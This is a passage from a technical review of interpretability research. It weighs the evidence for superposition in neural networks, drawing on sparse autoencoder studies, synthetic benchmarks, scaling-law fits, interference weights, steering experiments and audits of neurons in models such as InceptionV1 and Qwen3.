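Under some conditions, the activity does determine the feature directions, even with more features than dimensions. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove this for inputs that contain at most a fixed number of features, with non-negative values that are not too small on average. The directions have to be nearly orthogonal, and the features must rarely occur together. For every pair, the condition is

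$$\frac{q}{p} \ll \frac{1}{\sqrt d},$$

where *p* is the probability of the rarer feature. Any other dictionary that satisfies the conditions and reproduces the data then has almost the same directions, apart from their order and length and the possible splitting of a feature into several.

With 10,000 features, the condition requires that the feature that most often co-occurs with a given feature be present well under 1% of the times the given feature is. The features "dog" and "animal" are far from meeting it, since every dog is an animal and *q*/*p* is therefore 1. Even independent features can violate the condition. If a common feature, such as "is a noun", is present in 5% of inputs, every feature independent of it has a *q*/*p* of at least 0.05, so that single feature would break the condition.

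The theorem also applies only when comparing dictionaries that meet all its conditions. In the animal example, the merged dictionary passes the co-occurrence test because its two latents are never active at once, but its directions are far from orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. The true dictionary has orthogonal directions but fails the co-occurrence test. Since neither dictionary meets all the conditions, the theorem can't be used to choose between them.

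The threshold does seem to matter in practice. Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders with 2,048 latents on 256 features in 48 dimensions, with up to three features per input. The share of features recovered fell sharply as the highest *q*/*p* approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%. If features were chosen at random, a given pair would have a *q*/*p* of at most about 0.8%, so features could be somewhat correlated without nearing the threshold. Their training method adjusts each latent's offset to keep it active at a chosen rate. They prove that a simplified version finds all the features under further assumptions, including random feature directions.

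Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, even though they assume independent features. They conclude that autoencoders generally fail to recover the features exactly unless the features are so sparse that almost no input contains two. In one example, two features with values 1.0 and 0.8 have opposite directions, and the autoencoder reads them as 0.2 and 0. In another, three features 120 degrees apart have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the autoencoder reads them as 0.3, 0 and 0.

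Much of this loss happens before the autoencoder is applied, because in both arrangements different feature values can produce the same activations. The examples therefore show limits on what the layer stores as well as on what sparse autoencoders can recover.

Cui and colleagues claim that, for extremely sparse features, the true directions are the only best solution to a loss with no sparsity penalty when there are as many latents as features. This claim needs an extra condition. For example, if four features point in the positive and negative directions along the two axes of a plane, a ReLU autoencoder whose four directions are rotated by 45 degrees also reconstructs every point exactly, using two active latents instead of one. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so minimizing the loss can yield either one. Limiting each input to one active latent would rule out the rotated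 dictionary.

### A larger test, and attempts at a remedy

Most tests with known features used only a few, but *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 per dimension. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can appear only with its parent and siblings exclude each other. Other correlations link features across trees. An average input contains 34 features. The autoencoders had 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because this is probably also true of autoencoders for language models.

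Each autoencoder latent received an F1 score for how well it detected the feature it matched best. F1 combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that it catches, and a perfect score is 1. The best autoencoders averaged about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The two averages cover somewhat different features, but the classifiers show that a simple readout could detect the features accurately, so most of the difficulty was in finding the directions without labels.

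Stronger correlations improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1, as expected if latents were mixing related features. An autoencoder that picks its latents one at a time, subtracting each contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further and its recovery got worse, because its more powerful encoder had become better at fitting the overlaps between features.

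Matryoshka autoencoders had the highest F1. They must reconstruct the activations from their first few latents alone, then from progressively larger groups. This discourages absorption, because an animal latent that does not fire on dogs would worsen the reconstruction from the first group. But the first group is in effect a very narrow autoencoder, so it is prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance absorption against hedging by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss. With one parent feature and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect recovery. When the children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. On a language model, moderate weights improved several scores but did not eliminate absorption or hedging.

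Chanin worked on all four sets of tests, which use similar synthetic data. The benchmark also assigns feature directions at random, regardless of which features occur together, whereas training tends to arrange related features according to their correlations. It is unclear whether that arrangement would make the features easier or harder to recover.

Cui and colleagues propose a different remedy, which gives more weight in the reconstruction error to the parts of the activity that seem least mixed. This raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The score measures how well one language model can predict when a latent is active from another model's description of it. A higher score means that the latents are easier to describe, but not necessarily that they match the network's features.

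### Readable latents from random directions

Latents that are easy to describe can have directions that training has barely changed. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, who kept the directions of sparse autoencoders close to their random starting points during training. On several common evaluations, these autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. Such evaluations test how well a description predicts a latent's activity, or how the output changes when a researcher edits the network's activations along the latent's direction.

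Comparing a dictionary of random directions with known features would show that it hasn't recovered them. In SynthSAEBench, a random direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with the closest of the 16,384 true directions. Evaluations that give random and trained directions similar scores must therefore be measuring something other than recovery. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes how to check three standard scores by testing whether they rise and fall with true recovery on the synthetic benchmark. This check is impossible on a language model because nobody knows its features.

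Finding interpretable latents with a sparse autoencoder is only weak evidence of superposition. The latents may not match the network's features, and even if they do, those features could be orthogonal. To show superposition, a researcher would also need to recover more features than the activation space has dimensions, and check that the autoencoder hadn't inflated the count by splitting one feature across several latents or by creating latents for combinations of features.

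A sparse autoencoder's failure to recover features is weak evidence against superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* bases its feature counts on the expectation that sparse autoencoders should recover the features if networks use superposition. SynthSAEBench contradicts this expectation, because its features are in superposition by construction and the best autoencoder still performs well below classifiers trained on labelled data. If an autoencoder learns a poor dictionary from a trained network, that could mean the network has no features in superposition, or only that its features are correlated and the autoencoder has merged them.

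## Evidence for superposition inside trained language models

Most of the evidence that researchers cite for superposition in language models comes from sparse autoencoders. Some also comes from how loss falls as models get wider, and from the weights of a transformer small enough to examine in full. Each kind of evidence bears on only some of the four tests: whether feature directions overlap, whether a layer holds more recoverable features than dimensions, whether later layers use those features, and whether features share dimensions because there are too few.

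### Dictionaries for two language models

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer. One of these neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and most of the detailed analysis concerns one with 4,096.

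One team member scored a random sample of neurons and latents on how clear and consistent their meanings were. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. When the team forced the latent for Arabic script to stay active, the model wrote Arabic.

The ratings fit superposition, but they would also fit a rotation, and autoencoders with almost random directions can do well on similar evaluations. The ratings also depend on which inputs make a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap instead looked at what neurons add to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The Arabic experiment is better evidence, because it shows that the rest of the model responds to the direction. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a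 fairly weak method, the sparse autoencoder, which reads the activity in much the same way as an MLP layer does. They worried that stronger dictionary-learning algorithms would extract features that the model itself cannot access.

Some researchers first tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, and a small example shows why. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next token. Exactly one of four equally likely features, A to D, is present, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and guesses among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, or 0.69.

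The loss therefore favours a polysemantic neuron, even though no decoder could tell A from B. Limited capacity causes the mixing here, but this is not superposition because the features cannot be recovered. Polysemantic neurons in a language model could arise the same way, so even good evidence of limited capacity would not establish superposition.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activity. Many latents had recognisable meanings that held across languages, and some also responded to images, although the autoencoders were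 trained only on text.

The most famous latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They also searched the MLPs in the first half of the model for neurons that behaved like the latents. For 82% of latents, the most similar neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The autoencoder thus found directions that no single neuron represents. This does not show that the neurons mix unrelated features, because a broad concept and a narrower one inside it can also have a low correlation.

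### Why a large dictionary is not a count

Superposition often seems to follow almost directly from these dictionaries. *Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that the millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet far outnumber the model's dimensions, so their directions must be nearly orthogonal, and that superposition is therefore an observed property of trained models. Bricken and colleagues similarly concluded that 512 neurons can represent tens of thousands of features, because larger dictionaries kept producing new ones.

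The directions in these arguments belong to the autoencoder, which can have many more of them than the network has features. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores two features at right angles, both always present with positive values, so that its activity fills a quarter of the plane. An autoencoder has 100 latents whose directions are spread evenly across that quarter, and it keeps only the largest latent for each input. Some latent always lies within half a degree of the activity, so one active latent rebuilds the vector with a squared error below 0.01% of its squared length. All 100 latents are useful, and each has a clear meaning, such as "the first feature is about twice as strong as the second", but the layer has only two features, and they do not overlap.

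In the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent responded to San Francisco. It split into two in the dictionary with 4 million latents, and into 11 in the largest. The model may well distinguish 11 aspects of San Francisco, but a dictionary does not show whether the model stores them as 11 features or as combinations of a few features.

The number of latents also depends on training. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

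| Latents | Share dead | Latents still active |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The number of active latents grew more than tenfold across the three cases, even though the network was the same. Anthropic has not disclosed the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, so nobody outside the company can calculate the ratio of latents to dimensions.

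*Superposition as Lossy Compression* tries to correct for rarely used latents. It takes each latent's share $s_i$ of the total activity and calculates

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i s_i \ln s_i\Big),$$

which equals the number of latents if they are all equally active and is smaller otherwise. In one MLP of Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents became active at least once, but this measure gave only 5,600. Both numbers exceed the 512 dimensions of the residual stream into which the MLP writes. But the correction would not help in the example of the plane, where 100 equally active latents would still count as 100.

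A count could pass the test only if its features were defined independently of the dictionary, and Shi and colleagues found no count of recoverable features per dimension for a trained network. The dictionaries are therefore consistent with the central claim of the superposition hypothesis, but they do not measure it.

When there are more directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. They can be nearly orthogonal or form groups that point in similar directions, and to some extent they do form such groups.

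### Related features lie close together

The directions nearest to the Golden Gate Bridge latent belong to latents for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco. Bricken and colleagues had already found that related features cluster in the one-block model. Networks trained on independent, equally important features give no reason to expect this, because no two of those features are more closely related than any other two. Toy networks trained on real word statistics also produce clusters, but these clusters can have causes other than a shortage of dimensions.

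The autoencoder also contributes to the clustering. When a larger dictionary splits one latent into 11, the new directions tend to be close together. In the plane example, neighbouring latents are less than a degree apart, although the layer's two features are at right angles. So two related latents can overlap whether or not the network's own features do.

If the clusters are real, they pass the overlap test for related features and help explain neurons that respond to several San Francisco landmarks. Explaining a neuron that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text requires overlap between largely unrelated features. Any such overlaps would be small and scattered over many pairs, so a map of nearest neighbours would not reveal them.

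### Loss and model width

If interference between features causes errors, wider models should make fewer of them. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives the size of this effect from a toy autoencoder. The squared error from interference is proportional to the squared overlap between feature directions, which averages about 1/*m* if many directions spread evenly through *m* dimensions. The loss from interference should therefore be proportional to 1/*m*, so doubling the width should halve it.

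A model without superposition behaves differently, because its loss comes from features that it ignores. Liu and colleagues gave the *i*-th most common feature a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. A model that represents only the *m* most common features perfectly has a loss proportional to $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$ when α is above 1. With strong superposition, by contrast, the trained toy models had a loss close to

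$$L \propto m^{-\max\{1,\; 2(\alpha-1)\}} .$$

Token frequencies in text have an α close to 1. At that value, the first formula predicts that extra width helps very little, and the second predicts an exponent of 1.

To test this on language models, Liu and colleagues used four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They split each model's loss into a part that depends on the model's width, $m$, and a remainder that exists because no model can predict text perfectly. The width-dependent part was proportional to $1/m^{0.91}$, with an uncertainty of ± 0.04 in the exponent. Doubling the width therefore reduces this part by about 47%, close to the predicted 50%. From published results on the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. If these margins are standard errors, both exponents are about two standard errors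 below the predicted value of 1.

The result favours strong over weak superposition if the toy model describes language models well. But an exponent near 1 may have other causes. Wider models in these families usually have more layers too, so the fitted effect of width includes the effect of depth. Liu and colleagues suggest that the losses from limited width and limited depth are of similar size and shrink together, but they have no formula for the effect of depth. They also cite another theory that predicts a loss proportional to 1/*m* because the errors of many noisy units average out. That theory mainly concerns models with more capacity than they need.

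The toy model also does not explain why a language model would be in strong superposition. Liu and colleagues produced strong superposition in the toy model by adding a term to the optimizer that pulls every feature direction towards length 1. They note that language models are not trained with such a term, and they leave the reason for superposition in those models to later work.

Liu and colleagues directly measured only the output layer, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies its final activity by this matrix to produce a score for every token. They treated each token as a feature and each row as its direction, and found that the squared overlaps between rows averaged roughly 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions. But this is almost unavoidable. With 50,000 tokens and 1,000 dimensions, the lowest possible average is 0.00098, and random directions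 would give 0.001. The measurement shows that the rows are spread fairly evenly, as random rows would be.

The output layer passes the overlap test, and the model uses these directions, since they determine its predictions. Recoverability is less clear, because the output layer ranks possible next tokens and only one of them actually comes next. This is much easier than recovering many features present at once. The comparison across widths is the closest thing to a test of whether a shortage of dimensions matters, but it measures the whole model's loss and does not show that unrelated features separate in wider models. Shi and colleagues add that the study did not measure intermediate layers, so it provides no direct evidence about MLP neurons.

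### Interference in the weights

Turner and colleagues looked directly for harmful interference in a one-block transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. A virtual weight is the total direct effect that one unit, either a token or a learned feature, has on another through the residual stream. The model has 16.8 million virtual weights between input and output tokens alone, but only about 2.1 million parameters to set them, split between the matrix that writes tokens into the stream and the one that reads them out. Training therefore can't set each virtual weight separately, and changing a useful one also changes others, some of which may become harmful.

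In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) found that a weight's effect on the loss predicts whether it is such a by-product or part of the computation the network was trained to perform. The later study applies this idea to a model trained on real text and code, using two measures.

A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. Let *a* be the list of changes that the weight makes to the score of each output token, and let *p* be the model's probabilities for those tokens. The effectiveness is

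$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where the variance counts each token in proportion to its probability and the average is over the training text. For example, a weight that adds 1 to the score of a token with probability 0.1 has an effectiveness of 0.045 in that context. A weight that adds 2 to the score of a token with probability one in a million has an effectiveness of only 0.000002. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove the weight, so it is negative if the model predicts better without it.

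Turner and colleagues' main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". However, the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token is the one to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It persists because it does very little. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", and other parts of the model already make "utions" very improbable in these contexts. When they ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, both plausible continuations.

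To study the whole model, they replaced the MLP with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input. This gave about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01, which corresponds to a 1% lower probability for the correct token. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful, while moderately effective weights were a mixture of helpful and harmful.

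Removing interference did not make the model simple. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of all the weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the computation would look simpler if described in terms of, for example, languages or parts of speech.

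The "IN" example is unusually clean evidence because both units are tokens, so identifying the features doesn't require a dictionary. It shows that directions in the residual stream overlap in a way that affects the output. This fits the standard account, in which training leaves overlaps in place if they do little harm.

The claim that the narrow stream causes this connection is an inference, based on the argument that nothing would make the weight large if training could set it directly. Training a transformer with a wider residual stream on the same text would test this claim. Training for longer might also help test it, since the loss was still falling when training stopped. The example is about the residual stream, where even Linsefors expects compression, so it does not show why neurons are polysemantic.

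### Whether features are directions

All of this evidence depends on treating features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the strong claim that all features are directions from the weak claim that some are. It lists counterexamples to the strong claim, including the circles that represent days of the week, and many studies that support the weak one. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for meaningful directions as overwhelming. Superposition requires only the weak claim, as Shi and colleagues point out, provided that the features said to overlap are directions.

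Hewitt argues that researchers should not rely on either of two assumptions behind the picture of features as directions. The first is that a stronger feature means a longer vector in the same direction. A single vector that steers four tasks, each at a different strength, contradicts this. The second is that adding two vectors combines their features. To test this, Hewitt trained two steering vectors that each produced a different behaviour, but whose sum produced a third, unrelated one. Hewitt found all these vectors by using gradient descent to make the desired outputs more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions.

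One could object that a vector built to behave strangely is not one of the model's own features. Hewitt replies that vectors made in other ways are no more natural. Researchers often make steering vectors by subtracting the average activity on one set of examples from the average on another, and an average of many activity vectors may be an odd point for the model. Vectors trained by gradient descent also steer better. Hewitt accepts that a precise definition of naturalness may exclude the counterexamples, and invites critics to propose one. The experiments do not rule out that some directions are truly linear.

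The objection seems stronger to me than the reply when applied to superposition, because superposition concerns what the model writes into a layer in normal use. A model could store every feature as a direction and still respond to Hewitt's vectors in this way, because later layers apply thresholds. For example, a later layer might trigger behaviour A when the reading along one direction reaches 1, and behaviour B when the reading along a second direction reaches 1, with B switching A off. A steering vector with readings of 1 and 0.6 would then produce A. Doubling its strength would raise the readings to 2 and 1.2, so it would produce B instead.

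The same mechanism can explain why adding two vectors can produce a behaviour that neither produces alone. Suppose one vector has a reading of 1 for behaviour A and 0.6 for behaviour C, and the other has a reading of 1 for behaviour B and 0.6 for C. Separately, they produce A and B. Their sum has a reading of 1 for A, 1 for B and 1.2 for C, so C can switch the other two off. Nobody has shown that Hewitt's models work like this, but the example shows that the experiments do not refute superposition.

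If one direction can cause four behaviours at different strengths, then the behaviour at one strength is weak evidence of what the direction represents at another. This weakens the evidence from steering experiments that later layers use features. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment, for example, set the latent to ten times its normal maximum. Removing a feature, or changing it within its usual range, is a better test. A feature's connections to later parts of the model may also help, since Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports, as a preliminary result, that they predict which features will steer behaviour.

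Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* found a similar gap between steering and dictionaries. For 950 concepts in the language model Gemma-2-2B-IT, Shukla checked whether the dictionary's matching latent was among the 20 most prominent in the concept's steering vector. Across four steering methods and five layers, this happened at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The steering vectors may work without representing the concepts, or the dictionary may have the wrong latents. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, and correlated features could contribute to both. For example, *Signatures of Steerability* warns that a steering vector made from examples about Christmas may also contain December, because the two tend to be mentioned together.

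Superposition can cause side effects in steering. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in two dimensions. Their directions cannot all be at right angles, so changing one concept also changes others. The paper uses this example to argue against the idealised linear picture, in which separate concepts have orthogonal directions. The superposition hypothesis has always allowed directions that are not orthogonal.

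*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) proposes a different format, in which a feature is a pattern of positive and negative signs on a small set of coordinates. It reports tens to hundreds of thousands of such features in models with 2,560 to 5,120 dimensions, with a typical feature using between 15 and 106 coordinates. The paper attributes this capacity to the very large number of possible sign patterns, and says that features need not compete for orthogonal directions. It does not claim to refute superposition.

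The two accounts are more similar than they appear, because a decoder can detect a sign pattern by reading along a direction. It adds the coordinates that should be positive and subtracts those that should be negative. Two random patterns that each use 50 of 2,560 coordinates share about one coordinate, so their directions have an overlap of about 0.02 and are almost orthogonal, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. The number of possible patterns also does not indicate how many a model can use together, because two features that need opposite signs on the same coordinate cannot both have their full pattern in one input.

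## Direct study of neurons in trained networks

The superposition hypothesis began with individual neurons, which researchers can still study directly. Early studies matched many neurons to recognisable concepts but also found many that seemed mixed or unintelligible. Three reports from October and November 2026 found that most neurons in modern networks have one main function or a few related ones. The reports used newer networks and better tools than the earlier studies, but they also counted functions differently.

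### Why researchers gave up on neurons

In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found the circuit in InceptionV1 that introduced the phenomenon of superposition. The network detects cars by combining wheels and windows, and the car signal then seemed to spread into neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

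Suppose four neurons each respond with 1 to a different kind of dog and with 0.5 to any car. A later neuron can read out the car feature by adding the four outputs, subtracting 1.5 and applying a ReLU, even though none of the four responds only to cars. A car gives 4 × 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.5, while a single dog gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. Two different kinds of dog in one image would also give 0.5 and produce a false detection of a car, so the scheme's reliability depends on how often the stored features occur together.

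The cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, for instance, uses it to introduce the idea to beginners.

Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to explain the neurons of another. Cammarata now writes that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by their most generous measure. In the same year, a human rater's median interpretability score for neurons in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model was 0. Low scores may reflect poor explanations, so they do not show that the neurons are polysemantic.

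High scores were not reliable either, because Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that random directions can look as meaningful as neurons. Shone and Dunlap cite the same study for a second problem, that explanations of a neuron change with the dataset. Both problems could have the same cause. Suppose a dataset covers 100 topics, and texts on the same topic produce similar activity. Some topic lies furthest along any direction, even a random one, so the texts with the highest values will mostly be about that topic. In a dataset with other topics, a different one lies furthest along the same direction, so the direction seems to have a new meaning.

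*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) applies this warning to the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that predicted those situations. Sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The paper recommends testing every finding against an explicit alternative. For a neuron that looks meaningful, an obvious alternative is that a random direction would look just as meaningful.

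### The car circuit reread

Cammarata now thinks that the 2020 paper misinterpreted the car circuit, because no later neuron recovers the car signal from the dog neurons. Cammarata attributes the spread of the car signal to ordinary generalization and composition. It was the only circuit of this kind that the team showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

If this is right, superposition does not explain why these dog neurons respond to cars. A researcher might still be able to decode the car from them, but storing it there would not help the network. But the network could also read out the car using several neurons together, and a search for one neuron with the right weights might miss this. A more general test would subtract the car's contribution from the dog neurons and check whether the network gets worse at recognising cars.

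The lack of a second example is weaker evidence. It may mean that such circuits don't exist, but it may also be because most of the field stopped tracing circuits through neurons after 2020 and turned to learned features.

Cammarata's reinterpretation of neuron 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes is hard to test with sparse autoencoders. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found that sparse autoencoders split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. But a neuron that detected a V in both cat faces and car fronts might also split into a cat part and a car part, since the two kinds of image differ in many other ways.

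### InceptionV1 with a better architecture

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable when researchers first studied it. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes of a kind that helps deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret. Versions spanning a 300-fold range in size were all "broadly legible", a looser standard.

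The retraining is good evidence that the number of neurons alone did not force the original network to have polysemantic ones. Jermyn and colleagues had made the same argument with toy networks, where changing only the training produced more monosemantic neurons without increasing the loss. However, a better architecture can also change how much information a layer has to carry. For example, many modern networks have connections that let information bypass a layer, so the layer no longer has to pass it on. Cammarata's explanation is that architectural problems made the later layers "overflow", which is hard to distinguish from a lack of capacity.

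The last layer is also where neurons can most easily represent one feature each. InceptionV1 sorts images into about 1,000 classes, and its last layer has 1,024 neurons (counting each neuron once, although it is applied across the whole image). That is roughly one neuron per class, so the layer would not need superposition to represent the classes.

The smaller versions are therefore a better test. In them, Cammarata found coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but none that responded to unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis instead predicts that a layer with fewer neurons than classes would use the same neurons for unrelated classes, since image classes almost never occur together and sharing neurons would cause very little interference.

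Coarser neurons are still a sign of limited capacity. When a network can't keep all its features separate, merging similar ones usually takes the fewest inputs. A neuron for both saloon cars and hatchbacks can use the same wheel and window detectors for both, while a neuron for saloon cars and cat faces needs two sets of inputs. The toy networks with correlated features also merged related features when they ran out of dimensions. Cammarata's observation therefore counts against superposition in this network, but not against the idea that limited capacity gives neurons broad meanings.

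### How neurons grow

Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalization" for the way a neuron adds related meanings, as when one went from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself". The idea first appeared in a 2021 paper on multimodal neurons, before Cammarata had watched neurons grow during training. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still produces messy deep layers, even the hardest to interpret of the neurons he followed were adding reasonable, related meanings.

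This account and superposition make different predictions about correlation. Features in superposition should share a neuron when they seldom occur together, because that keeps interference low. Offshoots should be related to the original meaning, so many of them will occur with it more often than by chance. "Diy" and "do it yourself", for example, probably appear in many of the same texts. If most of the meanings that share a neuron are of this kind, the standard argument for superposition, which assumes rare and independent features, explains them poorly.

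A chain of small, sensible steps can connect almost any two things, which is a problem for explaining a neuron's meanings by its history. Even if the history explains why a neuron responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", the trained neuron is still ambiguous to later layers, which may have to tell the two meanings apart.

### An audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata also reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were considered. Results were similar in other models, including some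 with trillions of parameters.

Neurons have two poles in these models because they are not simple ReLU units. They compute

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u,$$

where *g* and *u* are two different weighted sums of the input. SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, close to *g* when *g* is large and positive and close to zero when it is strongly negative. The first sum therefore acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of *u* determines whether the output is positive or negative.

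Counting each pole separately can hide superposition. The most common arrangement in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks was a pair of features in opposite directions, and the accidental pairs in Lecomte and colleagues' work also had opposite signs. If a neuron in Qwen3-32B represented two unrelated features this way, an audit of poles would count both poles as clean. Finding that 90% of poles are clean therefore does not show how often a neuron's two poles are related. If poles were clean independently of each other, only 81% of neurons would have two clean poles, and some of those neurons would still represent two unrelated features.

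The two poles add opposite vectors to the residual stream, which limits how freely they can represent different things. For example, if the positive pole makes the word "cat" more likely, the negative pole makes it less likely. This may encourage related meanings, but it doesn't guarantee them.

### Sparse and predictable neurons

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, gave a more technical account on 10 November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. They asked whether the neurons are sparse, whether each neuron has few roles, and whether a short description predicts when it fires.

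In a test of sparsity, setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on every forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would reduce the probability of the correct token by about 6% on average. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

Neurons can activate sparsely and still be polysemantic. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's fourth-power network, each input strongly activates only a few neurons, yet every neuron is used for at least ten inputs. The sparsity result shows that researchers can ignore most neurons on a given token, but not how many meanings the remaining neurons have.

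The second test addresses that question more directly. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused a neuron to fire and how later parts of the model used its output. They then grouped firings with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that mattered far more than the others. This is evidence against the kind of polysemantic neuron in the fourth-power network, which should have ten or more modes because different inputs drive it.

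This method may count two unrelated features as one mode if they share most of their upstream neurons, because their circuits will look alike. Rare modes are also easy to miss. If one in 1,000 strong firings belongs to a second mode, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one. Tigges and colleagues did find some rare modes, such as one for "tornado" in a neuron for "Colorado", and they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

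For the third test, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers evaluated in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- A simulation of the neuron's activity on each token, based on the description, recovered 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron. This applies to strong activations.
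- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right about 95% of passages of each kind. In a million ordinary passages, the judge would pick 950 correctly and 49,950 wrongly, so only about 2% of its picks would be right. Random text is also an easy comparison. The description "ships" would separate a Titanic neuron's passages from random ones, but not from passages about other ships.

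Writing text that activates a neuron more strongly than any previous example is harder to do by luck, but it tests only the neuron's strongest trigger. A description can also pass any of these tests while listing several unrelated meanings. For example, "cat faces or the fronts of cars" could predict a polysemantic neuron's activations very well. This does not undermine the paper's main claim that neurons are practical units to study even though not all of them have a single meaning.

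Tigges and colleagues also ran random-direction baselines, the control needed in light of Bolukbasi and colleagues' work. Without these baselines, a small number of modes might reflect how texts cluster rather than anything special about neurons.

### What a neuron adds to the output

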